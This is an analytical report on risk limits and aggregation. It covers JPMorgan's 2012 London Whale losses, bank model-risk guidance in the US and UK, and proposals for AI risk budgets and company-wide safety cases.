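JPMorgan limited value at risk, the loss it expected to exceed on only one day in 20, to $125 million for the whole bank and $95 million for its Chief Investment Office (CIO). The bank-wide figure allowed for diversification, so it was not the sum of the units' figures. Unit limits were meant to keep any one business from taking too much risk, while the bank-wide limit was meant to catch a dangerous combination of risks that looked acceptable in each unit.

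The CIO also had four other kinds of limit. Two restricted how much it could lose if credit spreads widened, a third restricted its losses in stress tests, and the fourth set the amount of actual losses that called for attention. The bank could check all of these without knowing what its other units were doing.

The bank's policy required a unit over its limit to take immediate steps to get back under it, unless everyone who had granted the limit and everyone bound by it approved an exception. A trader therefore couldn't raise a limit alone. But the people who granted the bank-wide limit were also responsible for the bank's profits.

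### Two weeks in January

The bank exceeded its $125 million limit on January 16 and stayed above it for four days. An internal email attributed the rise to the CIO's credit portfolio, where risk had climbed steadily since the end of December as traders added positions to "balance the book". The CIO was also over its own limit.

On January 23 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved raising the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million until the end of the month, an increase of only 12%. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) explains that the bank raised the limit because it expected lower figures from a new model. The bank wasn't planning to sell anything to get back under $125 million.

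The CIO had been developing that model since 2011 because it thought the old one overstated its risk, so the model was not invented to get around the January breach. After the breach, though, staff wanted it approved quickly. In one email that month, staff advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR", the groups that checked the bank's models. In another, they predicted that, once the new method became official, "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday."

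The bank approved the model on January 30 and applied it to the figures for January 27. The CIO's value at risk for that day was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The switch moved the CIO from 39% above its limit to 31% below it, with no change in its positions.

Halving every reading has the same effect as doubling the limit. On the old scale, the CIO could now run a value at risk of about $190 million instead of $95 million. If it had asked for a limit of $190 million, somebody would have had to explain why the bank should accept twice the risk, but the new model allowed the same increase under the label of a technical improvement.

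JPMorgan could have separated the two decisions simply by adjusting the limit when it changed the model. If a new model halves the measured risk of the same portfolio, the bank can keep the limit as strict as before by halving it to $47.5 million. The bank may have good reason to leave the limit unchanged, since a limit based on exaggerated readings is stricter than anyone intended. But leaving it unchanged is a decision to allow more risk, and the people who own the limit should make that decision separately from the people who judge the model.

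### Dividing by the wrong number

The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data between them by hand. The reviewers knew about some of these problems and approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would fix them. The bank's own task force later found that the CIO hadn't fixed them and that the model's arithmetic contained a mistake.

To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the intended result was

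10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%

but the spreadsheet produced

10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change it affected. Value at risk depends on how much prices and rates move, so the reported figure was too low. The task force couldn't say exactly how much of the fall in that figure came from the error, because it might not have affected every product and changes in correlation could have offset part of its effect.

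JPMorgan reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. On May 10 it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The portfolio had tripled in size during that quarter.

Value at risk would have been a poor guide to this portfolio even without the mistake, because it measured possible losses over one day and the bank needed months to sell. A measure used for capital requirements covered a year, and in February it showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion. A CIO risk manager dismissed the results as "garbage". The eventual loss was very close to that figure, but this was partly luck, since the measure estimates a loss that a bank should exceed only once in 1,000 years rather than the loss to expect in the coming year.

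### More than 330 breaches

The new model brought value at risk back under its limit, but the CIO kept exceeding its other limits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted six breaches in the second half of 2011, more than 170 in the first quarter of 2012 and 160 in April, for a total of over 330 in four months, or about four per trading day. The count appears to include the same limit again on each day it stayed broken, so the total includes breaches that the bank allowed to continue as well as new ones.

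The clearest case was a limit on how much the portfolio's value could change if credit spreads widened by a hundredth of a percentage point. The CIO was over this limit in January and at more than ten times the limit by April. Its risk managers objected that the limit was out of date and that it added together positions in safe and risky companies as if their spreads always moved equally. Their objection was reasonable, because this method can badly misstate the risk of a hedged portfolio. That was a reason to replace the limit, but for months the bank neither replaced it nor complied with it.

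Managers generally treated a breach as a reason to discuss the limit, and traders could keep buying while the discussion went on. The Senate investigators found that the bank mostly disregarded breaches or ended them by raising the limit, and that breaches did not lead to a thorough review of the portfolio or to immediate cuts in risk. A limit that only prompts discussion can still be useful if the discussion is serious and someone then decides to reduce the risk.

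### Other measures that the unit disputed

Value at risk was one of at least three measures for which the CIO preferred a much lower figure.

| Measure | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk on January 27 | $132 million (old model) | $66 million (new model) |
| Risk-weighted assets | $40.3 billion (bank's researchers, December average) | $20.9 billion (CIO, January 16) |
| Loss for the year to March 16 | $593 million (at the middle of the market's price range) | $161 million (as reported) |

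The two figures for risk-weighted assets come from different dates, so the change in method may not explain the whole gap. But a March email about the portfolio shows how important the method had become to the traders: "We need to win on the methodology and then the diversification." The sender also warned that if they really had to reduce the portfolio, they could not defend their positions.

The third row concerns money already lost. Dealers quote a range of prices for a credit derivative, and traders normally value their positions near the middle. In early 2012 the CIO's traders began valuing theirs closer to whichever end of the range made their losses look smaller. This also weakened the limit on actual losses, because the bank could check only recorded losses against it. On April 10 the CIO first put its loss for the day at $5.7 million, then revised it to $394.7 million.

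The bank at first considered the valuations consistent with accounting rules. In July it said it no longer trusted them and reduced its first-quarter income by $660 million before tax. A limit on actual losses, like one based on a model, depends on judgment when products seldom trade, because somebody has to choose the prices.

### How the losses emerged

The portfolio's reported losses were $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. On March 23 Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, told the traders to stop trading. Two weeks later Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal reported that a JPMorgan trader in London was distorting the market, and that other traders called him the "London Whale". Dimon dismissed the matter on April 13 as a "tempest in a teapot". On May 10 the bank disclosed losses of about $2 billion, and by mid-July they had reached $5.8 billion.

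When the bank exceeded its overall limit in January, the portfolio had lost less than 2% of what it would eventually lose, and most of its later growth had not happened yet. If the bank had kept the limit at $125 million and stayed with the old model, it would have had to reduce risk only enough to get back under the limit, and it could have made those cuts outside the portfolio. But the CIO could hardly have gone on to add tens of billions of dollars of positions, because each addition that raised the bank's risk would have required a cut in another business or another exception from Dimon and Hogan.

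The CIO's own limits also triggered warnings in January, and some continued to do so after the bank-wide figure had fallen. Unlike these, the bank-wide limit drew the attention of the two people with the power to stop the growth. In principle, it also made the unit compete with the rest of the bank, since any risk the CIO used was unavailable to other traders.

### Was escalation the real problem?

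In July 2012, JPMorgan Chase described the CIO's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter as poor, and said that scrutiny had not kept up as the portfolio grew more complex. This is roughly the view that the limit worked as an alarm, but people failed to pass on the warning or respond to it. If this is the whole explanation, the bank needed better managers and clearer reporting, and could leave its rules on limits as they were.

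This is partly true. Traders understated their losses, so senior managers made decisions based on bad information. The CIO also had weaker oversight than JPMorgan's investment bank, partly because people saw it as a cautious unit that managed spare deposits. A hard limit wouldn't have helped much if nobody had known the size of the positions.

However, Dimon and Hogan knew about the January breach within a week and approved the higher limit. Reports of the CIO's later breaches also went regularly to managers and risk staff in the unit and across the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main supervisor of JPMorgan's national bank, received reports of the January breach and the new model but did not investigate. More escalation would have informed more people, but the bank would still have been free to change the limit.

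Under the new model, the CIO's official value at risk was well within its limit after January 30, so a manager who looked only at that figure had no breach to escalate. A company that uses a limit as a warning has to protect the measure behind it at least as carefully as a company that uses a limit to stop work automatically. The same applies to an AI company's capability thresholds, such as the one Anthropic redefined a week before the date of its August risk report.

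An automatic stop that made the bank sell as soon as it breached a limit could also have forced it to sell in a falling market, and this portfolio was so large that rapid sales would have increased the loss. A rule against adding risk during a breach would have avoided most of that problem, because the bank could have kept the portfolio the same size while it decided what to sell and whether the new model was sound.

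### What regulators required afterwards

On January 14, 2013, the Federal Reserve and the OCC each issued an order requiring JPMorgan to improve its oversight, risk management, models, valuations and internal audit, and the bank accepted both. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), published two days later, says that many of the required actions matched recommendations from the bank's own task force and some were already in place. In September, regulators in the US and Britain fined the bank about $920 million.

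A committee of JPMorgan's board also recommended that the directors who oversee risk receive more systematic reports on model approvals, on how management sets important limits and on what it does when a unit exceeds them. Under its recommendations, the bank would need those directors' consent to hire or dismiss the chief risk officer. This change matters because the chief executive and the chief risk officer both had to approve the January exception, and the risk officer's approval is a weak check if the chief executive alone can dismiss that officer.

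The bank replaced the senior CIO managers responsible for the losses and recovered pay from those most directly involved, and its board halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million. JPMorgan still earned a record $21.3 billion that year and could comfortably absorb the loss. The case therefore shows how a limit on trading failed, but it provides little evidence about whether the bank's capital would have been enough in a real crisis.

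The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wanted supervisors to look into large or lasting breaches and any new model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk. That policy would have given the OCC two reasons to examine the CIO in January. Guidelines the OCC adopted in 2014 require large banks to rank breaches by severity, decide in advance when to inform the board and the OCC, and explain in writing how they will resolve each breach. A bank may still resolve a breach by raising the limit, but it must document that decision.

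## Bank rules on models: risk judged singly and in the aggregate

In 2011 US regulators told banks to assess the risk of each mathematical model they use, both individually and in combination with their other models. Large banks run hundreds of models or more, so this is a close precedent for a company with 200 AI projects. But the regulators gave no method for calculating the combined risk, and when they rewrote the guidance in 2026, they left out generative AI.

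### What regulators asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve issued its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011, ten months before JPMorgan adopted the model that halved its reported trading risk. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter. A *model* here is a method that turns data and assumptions into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. *Model risk* is the potential for harm from decisions based on such estimates, either because the model is wrong or because people use a sound model for something it wasn't built to do.

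The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) recommends that a bank keep one inventory of all its models, including those in development or recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned checks, and how long the bank expects the model to stay valid. It should also list the model's inputs and their sources, which may be other models. A bank needs this list to see how its risks combine. For example, if 40 models rely on the same forecast of house prices and the forecast is wrong, staff can use the inventory to find all 40.

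People who neither built nor use a model, and have no stake in the result, should generally *validate* it (check that it works as intended). The bank should then review each model at least once a year. Regulators wanted "effective challenge" from critics with the right incentives, enough competence and the influence to get a model changed. They warned banks not to rely on a model's users for this, because users seldom object to a result that favours them. JPMorgan's traders, for example, disputed the model they thought overstated their risk but did not dispute the new one that understated it.

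The staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They may let a business use a model before validation is complete, but only temporarily and under other controls, such as a deadline or a cap on its use.

Banks can save effort by matching the amount of checking to a model's importance, or *materiality*, but a bank that judges materiality one model at a time can overlook a large combined risk. Suppose a bank lightly checks any model that could cost it less than $1 million, and has 150 of them. If all 150 draw on one faulty customer database, they could together cost nearly $150 million. The bank would have to look for shared inputs before deciding which models to check lightly.

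### A total without a formula

According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, aggregate risk depends on how models interact, the assumptions, data and methods they share, and anything else that could harm several models at once. The regulators say directors should make sure model risk stays "within their tolerance," but they did not specify a unit for that tolerance or a formula for comparing the bank's models with it.

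Banks have mostly used substitutes, such as a scorecard in which staff might rate each model from 1 to 5 for complexity, uncertainty and impact, then average the ratings. If 200 models average 2.4, the average stays at 2.4 when the bank adds another 200 just like them. It also stays the same if all the models switch to one data supplier, unless the scorecard has a line for that.

Another substitute is a count of problems, such as overdue validations. If 6 of 200 models are overdue, everyone can agree on the number and the board can set a limit on it. But the count measures whether staff validate models on time, not how much the bank could lose, and managers can lower it by extending deadlines.

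A bank can also hold extra capital against errors in its models. That gives a total in money, but the right amount depends heavily on how the errors are linked. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of each of 200 models cause gains or losses with a standard deviation of $1 million a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √200, or about $14 million. If they all move in perfect step, it is $200 million. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, it is

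√(200 + 200 × 199 × 0.1) ≈ 65

or $65 million. Staff would struggle to detect a correlation of 0.1 between any two models, yet across all of them it more than quadruples the total. A bank could know the size of every model's errors exactly and still set aside far too little.

There is little evidence on how well banks aggregate model risk. The consultancy Guidehouse wrote in 2020 that banks of all sizes still struggled with it. It said they had trouble collecting information across products, understanding which models shared data or fed into one another, and repeating the exercise over time. This is the firm's impression, and it was suggesting a remedy, but these difficulties are what one would expect when regulators ask for a total and leave the method to each bank.

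### Britain asks the board for an appetite

Britain's version, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate required capital. Its stated aim is to make model risk "a risk discipline in its own right." According to KPMG's summary (2023), the board should set a clear *appetite* for model risk, approve the policy for managing it and make somebody accountable. The bank should also keep an inventory of its models and sort them into tiers. JD Supra, a legal publisher, adds that the inventory should help a bank identify how its models depend on each other.

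Until recently, British banks could miss some of those links because they managed two groups of models separately. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* describes one yearly self-assessment for models that calculate capital and another for stress-testing models, which simulate a crisis. The two assessments often went to different committees on different timetables. If both groups used the same flawed forecast, each committee could see only the effect on its own models. An amendment in April 2026 brought stress-testing models under SS1/23, so banks can now combine the two inventories and send the board a single paper. The Prudential Regulation Authority says its expectations are not conditions for permission to use an internal model, so a bank that falls short doesn't automatically lose that permission.

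A "low appetite for model risk", like "low risk", is hard to divide into shares. A board could instead limit concentration, for example by ruling that no more than 20 important models may depend on one data source without a tested backup. Such a limit is attractive for AI because staff can check it by counting entries in the inventory, without estimating any probabilities. It doesn't measure how large the risk is, but it stops one kind of risk from growing unnoticed.

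### The 2026 rewrite leaves out generative AI

On April 17, 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate" as sound practice and cites shared data, assumptions and methods as reasons, as before. It defines materiality more precisely, by how much business depends on a model's output and by the model's purpose.

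In other respects the regulators asked for less. They dropped the yearly review and the sentence about the board's tolerance. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance covered every bank the two agencies supervised, in proportion to its size. The regulators also promised not to criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

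The new guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as a model that scores card payments for fraud. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," and tells banks to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for these systems. Even the old guidance fit chatbots awkwardly because it covered only models with quantitative output.

By June, regulators had begun asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On November 4, examiners received a separate framework, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order made "super intelligence" the US government's name for AI in general, not just for machines that outperform people.

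The OCC (2026) suggests grading each use of AI by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents, even though the advanced model would rank higher under AI developers' capability thresholds.

The OCC states that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI and that examiners should not infer "any requirement to aggregate SI risk" (SI stands for super intelligence). Examiners are to treat AI as something that changes a bank's existing risks, such as credit and operational risk, rather than as its own risk category.

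This is sensible because if an AI system approves a bad loan, the bank has a credit loss, and a separate AI total would count the same loss twice. But sorting losses by category can hide a common cause. Suppose a bank uses one language model to help approve loans, screen payments and answer customers, and a single fault in it would cost $30 million in each area. Three reports would each show a $30 million risk, perhaps within three separate limits, and nobody would have to report that one fault could cost $90 million.

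Banks may do more, though they are not required to. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that boards may set an appetite for AI risk, keep a complete inventory and have internal reports include concentrations.

| Rule | Risk of all models together | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2011 | banks should consider it | keeps model risk within its tolerance |
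| US guidance of 2026 | assessing it is sound practice | not mentioned |
| OCC framework for AI, 2026 | no requirement | may set an appetite for AI risk |
| UK principles, SS1/23 | inventory should reveal links between models | sets an appetite for model risk |

US regulators therefore still encourage a bank to consider the combined risk of its older models, but they don't encourage this for language models, which are more likely to share a supplier.

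### Why a second supplier helps less than it seems

*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under DORA, the EU's law on how well financial firms withstand technology failures. Third-party suppliers caused about a third of the failures, and EU regulators described the risk as highly interconnected.

The 2011 guidance already told banks to obtain a vendor's test results, check how well the product worked for their own business, and plan for the vendor withdrawing it. These steps help less if the replacement makes the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found shared errors among more than 350 language models, both on leaderboards and in a task where the models screened job applicants.

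This matters for validation as well as backups, because companies increasingly use one model to check another. Suppose an AI assistant answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and gets 100 wrong. A second model answers the same questions, and staff investigate whenever the two disagree. If the second model also gets 10% wrong, and its errors are independent of the assistant's, it will be wrong on about 10 of the 100 questions the assistant missed. It will choose the same wrong answer as the assistant on about three of those, so staff would miss those three errors.

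Suppose instead that the two models find the same questions hard, so the checker is wrong on 50 of those 100. If it chooses the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, staff would miss 30. The 50 is an invented figure, since the 60% applies only to cases in which both models are wrong. The checker's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a company that looked only at accuracy would not notice that its check had become ten times worse. Kim and colleagues also found that shared errors affect results when one model judges another's answers.

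### One model behind 200 approvals

Suppose a company has 200 projects that use the same language model, each approved by a different reviewer. If every reviewer relied on the same report about the model's safety, all 200 approvals depend on one test of the model. If there is a 5% chance that the model has a serious fault that the test missed, there is a 5% chance that all 200 approvals are unsound at once. Adding more approvals based on the same report doesn't reduce that chance, but further testing of the model might, provided it doesn't repeat the first test.

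The bank inventory offers a way to record this. Under the 2011 guidance, a variation of a model that needed its own validation got its own entry, cross-referenced to the other variations. The company could likewise give the shared model one entry and list the 200 projects under it, with the prompts, filters and data each one uses. Specialists would examine the shared model thoroughly, and project reviewers would check what their project added. If the provider updated the model, the company would know it had 200 approvals to reconsider.

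The company could also record the shared fault once, as a risk to the whole company, instead of separately in 200 files. That entry would have to show the loss if every project failed together. A reviewer who sees only an invoice-sorting tool has no reason to estimate that loss and no authority to act on it.

A shared model is also harder to withdraw. If validators find a fault in one credit model, a bank can withdraw it and fall back on manual review for one product, whereas the company would stop 200 projects by withdrawing its shared model. The staff who are supposed to restrict a faulty model would therefore face the most pressure to leave it running when a fault could do the most damage. A company can reduce that pressure by deciding beforehand which projects to shut down first and by testing whether the most important ones can run without the model.

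## Proposals for AI risk budgets and company-wide safety cases

US regulators asked banks to consider the combined risk of all their models but gave them no way to calculate it. AI researchers have since proposed several ways to set a total amount of risk and divide it. Most divide it among a model's capabilities or the parts of one system, and few divide it among all the projects a company runs. The proposals also assume that somebody has stated how much risk is acceptable, which AI companies generally haven't done.

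### Twelve policies without a stated tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organizes these decisions. The scale runs from 0% for a practice that a policy never mentions to 100% for an exemplary one, and a firm commitment scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

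Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored even lower on setting a risk tolerance. Only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) got more than 10%, and no company expressed its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. xAI, for example, specified more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but not the maximum probability it would accept for such an attack, so a company can't divide this tolerance among 200 projects.

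SaferAI produced these scores and derived the criteria from its own proposal for managing AI risk, so a low score partly means that a company hasn't adopted SaferAI's approach. The scores also measure what a company promises in its policy, and it may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The finding about probability and severity is more reliable than the scores because anyone can check it by reading the policies. Anthropic's current policy still has no such number.

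Ziosi and colleagues used a different method, reviewing the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and listing the open problems. They similarly concluded that rules for combining risks are often absent or implicit. That conclusion concerns the different risks of one system, such as cyberattacks and manipulation, rather than the total risk of many deployments. They also leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. If a company only adds up risks, a model with a high cyber risk can still be acceptable because its biological risk is very low.

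### SaferAI's budget for capabilities

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describe the proposal behind those criteria. They treat a risk tolerance as a budget that a developer may spend, in four steps:

1. Somebody sets the tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do this through a democratic process, as in aviation. Until they do, developers should set and publish their own.
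2. The developer divides the budget among capabilities. If it wants to improve its models' coding, it might give a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks.
3. For each share, experts set a pair of thresholds. One is for a *key risk indicator*, such as a model's score on a test. The other is for a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work.
4. When a model reaches the first threshold, the developer has to meet the second. If it can't, it puts development on hold.

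In one proposal's fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it against theft at security level 3. This is meant to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

Any two of the tolerance, the test score and the required safeguards determine the third. If a model would create a 5% yearly chance of such damage without safeguards, and its share of the budget is 1%, the safeguards have to remove at least 80% of the risk. If the next model has the same share but would create a 10% chance, its safeguards have to remove at least 90%.

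Campos and colleagues suggest connecting test scores to probabilities by asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that such links are still difficult to establish. Whoever revises the experts' estimates could also raise the permitted score from 60% to 70% without changing the official tolerance of 1%.

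Another weakness of the third step is that it turns the budget into a per-project limit. If a company has two models that each score 60% and have level 3 protection, both comply, but together they could create a risk of nearly 2%. To avoid this, the company would have to recalculate the thresholds whenever it added a model or a model's use grew substantially.

Campos and colleagues suggest a risk register in which a company enters, for each kind of risk, the level posed by its riskiest model. This could hide the company's combined risk. If five models each carry a 0.3% cyber risk, the register shows 0.3%, although the sum is 1.5%.

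### Budgets for the parts of one system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to track a budget while an AI system is running. They define risk as expected harm and divide it into three parts:

total risk ≈ data risk + hardware risk + model risk.

The budgets for the three parts add up to the system's total. A monitoring program observes the system's inputs and outputs and estimates how much each part contributes to the risk. It can then restrict or change a part that seems to be over its budget. The goal is to keep the chance that any part exceeds its budget during a chosen future period below a set limit.

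The sum is approximate because the parts can do harm together. If faulty data causes damage only when a model acts on it without checking, there is no single correct way to divide the damage between the data and the model. Banerjee and Raju therefore warn that keeping the sum of the estimates within the budget doesn't guarantee that the true total is. The budget also has to leave room for any error in the sum. If the total budget is 10 and the sum could be 2 too low, the estimates for the three parts can safely add up to only 8.

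The framework also distinguishes testing the total risk from testing the risk of each part. Suppose a system's three parts have budgets of 2, 3 and 5 and estimated risks of 1, 2 and 6. The total risk of 9 is within the total budget of 10, but the third part is over its own budget. A company with 200 projects has the same choice. Testing only the total lets one project use budget that another has left unused, while testing each project as well shows which project's risk has grown.

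Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that engineers can diagram a power grid and combine the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but can't break a modern AI model into mechanical parts in this way. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can estimate risk part by part inside an AI system. Dividing a risk budget among projects avoids some of this difficulty, because a company can observe how each project behaves without knowing which part of the model is responsible.

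### Budgets for each use

Bajaj, an independent researcher, gives every use of AI its own *failure budget*. The budgets in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) depend on what is at stake:

| Kind of use | Example | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | credit decisions, medical triage | 1 |
| Customer-facing | customer service chatbot | 5 |
| Internal | document search | 20 |
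| Experimental | prototypes | 100 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Bajaj wants legal, compliance, product and technical staff to jointly classify each use before anyone chooses a model.

For example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure. It has used

(3 + 2) ÷ 100 ÷ 1 = 5%

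of its budget. The paper's own worked example gives 50%, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.

This budget is a rate, like the limit per flight hour for airliners. It allows the credit assistant 33 critical failures a month, or 333 if requests grew tenfold. The example company also runs a chatbot with 500,000 monthly requests and a search tool with 50,000, whose budgets allow 2,500 and 1,000 weighted failures a month. Nobody set a limit for the whole company, but the three budgets together allow 3,600 weighted failures a month.

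A use can also appear to stay within its budget because nobody notices its failures. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning that no alert revealed them and people found them only later, through audits, complaints or manual reviews. Public incidents are not a random sample of failures, but if a company misses half of its failures, a use that appears to be at 60% of its budget is at 120%.

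The main advantage of failure budgets is that companies can measure them now, at least for failures common enough to count. They suit a chatbot that gives wrong refund advice much better than a model that might help somebody build a weapon.

### Dividing a board's ceiling

*Euler Allocation*, from the unsigned website Delegation Risk Framework, gives a detailed example of a budget that starts with the board of an AI research organization. The organization accepts $10 million of risk a year. Research and engineering get $4 million each, and operations gets $2 million. Engineering passes half of its share to code generation, which divides the $2 million among a coordinator, a code generator, a verifier and a human check. The generator gets the most, $800,000, because it can do the most harm.

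The site recommends Euler allocation, a banking method that bases each part's share of the total risk on how fast the total grows as that part grows. This requires a measure of risk that changes smoothly and doubles when every part doubles, as *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) explains. The site concedes that AI developers lack such a measure; Anthropic's safety levels, for instance, go up in steps.

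The site suggests using the whole system's probability of harm, which doesn't double when every part doubles. For 200 independent projects that each have a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 18.1%. Doubling the use of every project would raise it to 33%, not 36.2%. The Euler shares of the original 18.1% would sum to only about 16.4%, leaving 1.7 percentage points that aren't assigned to any project.

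Euler allocation requires a risk measure that doubles when every project doubles in size. Expected harm meets this requirement, but a company hardly needs the method for it because, unless projects interact, each project's share is its own expected harm. Euler allocation is more useful for measures of very bad years, such as expected shortfall, and to calculate those, a company has to know how its failures are linked. The site's *Introduction* describes this use of its framework for AI as "largely untested at scale".

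Equal shares are much simpler, and there is a mathematical argument for them. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers an agent that works in several steps with a fixed total allowance for error, and proves that equal shares give the highest guaranteed chance that every step succeeds. But the gain is tiny. If two steps share an allowance of 10%, equal shares guarantee

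0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

and shares of 9% and 1% guarantee

0.91 × 0.99 = 90.09%.

A harder step may need a larger share of the risk budget in practice, although equal shares did best of the three methods in the paper's tests. For a company, the difference between a medical chatbot and an invoice tool matters far more than a sixth of a percentage point.

Dividing the risk ceiling among projects by expected benefit, one of the considerations that Campos and colleagues recommend, can give a very different result. Suppose a medical chatbot would use half of a 1% ceiling and produce benefits worth $50 million a year, while fifty office tools would each use 0.01 percentage points and produce $2 million a year. Together the tools would also use half the ceiling but produce $100 million, so they would get their shares first. This method gets the most benefit from a given amount of risk if the estimates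 are right, but it gives each team a reason to overstate its benefits as well as understate its risk. The company also has to decide whether a dollar saved in its own offices counts as much as a dollar's worth of better health for a patient.

| Proposal | What gets a share | What the shares add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | a capability | a developer's risk tolerance |
| Banerjee and Raju | data, hardware and models | the budget for one system |
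| Bajaj | each use has its own limit | no total |
| Delegation Risk Framework | a division, team or component | the board's yearly budget |

### Making projects pay for risk

A company can also put a price on risk. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a proposed standard for AI agents that would match financial protection to what a customer could lose. For a task such as writing a report, it would be enough to hold the payment in escrow until the work is done. For currency trading and other tasks in which an agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter would cover the possible loss. The proposal compares this with performance bonds in construction and clearinghouses in financial markets.

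If an underwriter charged each of a company's 200 projects its expected loss plus a margin, the company could estimate its overall risk in dollars by adding up the premiums. Premiums wouldn't cap that risk, though, because the company could keep adding projects as long as each one earned more than its premium. The underwriter might impose its own cap, since a single fault in a shared model could lead to claims from all 200 projects at once. But that cap would protect the underwriter's own funds, and it would cover only harms that money can compensate for.

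### What a safety case covers

A company with a risk budget still has to show that it is keeping to it. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases in which developers argue first that an AI system's subsystems are safe, and then that the whole system is. Both steps are needed because subsystems that are safe on their own can fail together, for instance when one agent acts on another's false report. Ziosi and colleagues explain that under this and similar proposals, a developer would use a safety case to argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold during a particular deployment window. This is close to a risk ceiling because it specifies a harm, a probability and a period, but it covers only one system.

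Developers have used safety cases more narrowly, for particular risks. Google requires one when a model reaches a critical capability level, and OpenAI has proposed structured safety documentation for each major reinforcement learning run. A company with 200 projects could have a sound safety case for every model and still not know its total risk.

A company-wide safety case would argue for a broader claim, for example that the chance of AI causing more than $10 million of damage this year is below 1%. The company would have to show that:

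- its list of projects and their safeguards is complete and correct
- each project is within its share of the budget
- faults in shared models, filters or instructions can't push the total over the ceiling
- projects don't create additional risks when they interact

Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats would have made the first of these claims false, even if the company had argued well for the rest. British nuclear regulators already support a similar approach when they add up the risk quotas of a site's facilities and compare the total with the site's limit.

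In a company-wide safety case, doubts about individual project reviews add up, just as risks do. Suppose the company has 200 reviews, and each has a 1% chance of being badly wrong. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one review is wrong. The company therefore has to show that its total risk would stay below the ceiling even if several reviews were wrong. It could hold a quarter of its 1% ceiling in reserve and divide the rest equally, which gives each project 0.00375%. If five projects had ten times their permitted risk, the reserve would cover the extra 0.17 percentage points or so. If the reviews all relied on the same faulty test, though, the reserve would be far too small.

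### Safety cases and risk models

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends that developers build a separate risk model and use its results as evidence in the safety case. The risk model should describe every important path to harm and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. A safety case doesn't set out to do this, so the paper argues that developers should not use one as a substitute for estimating risk.

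They also warn that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities depend on each other. Suppose a cyberattack has three steps, and each succeeds 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries. But if an attacker who is skilled enough for the first step usually manages the other two, the chance could be close to one in ten. A safety case based on the first figure would then understate the risk nearly a hundredfold.

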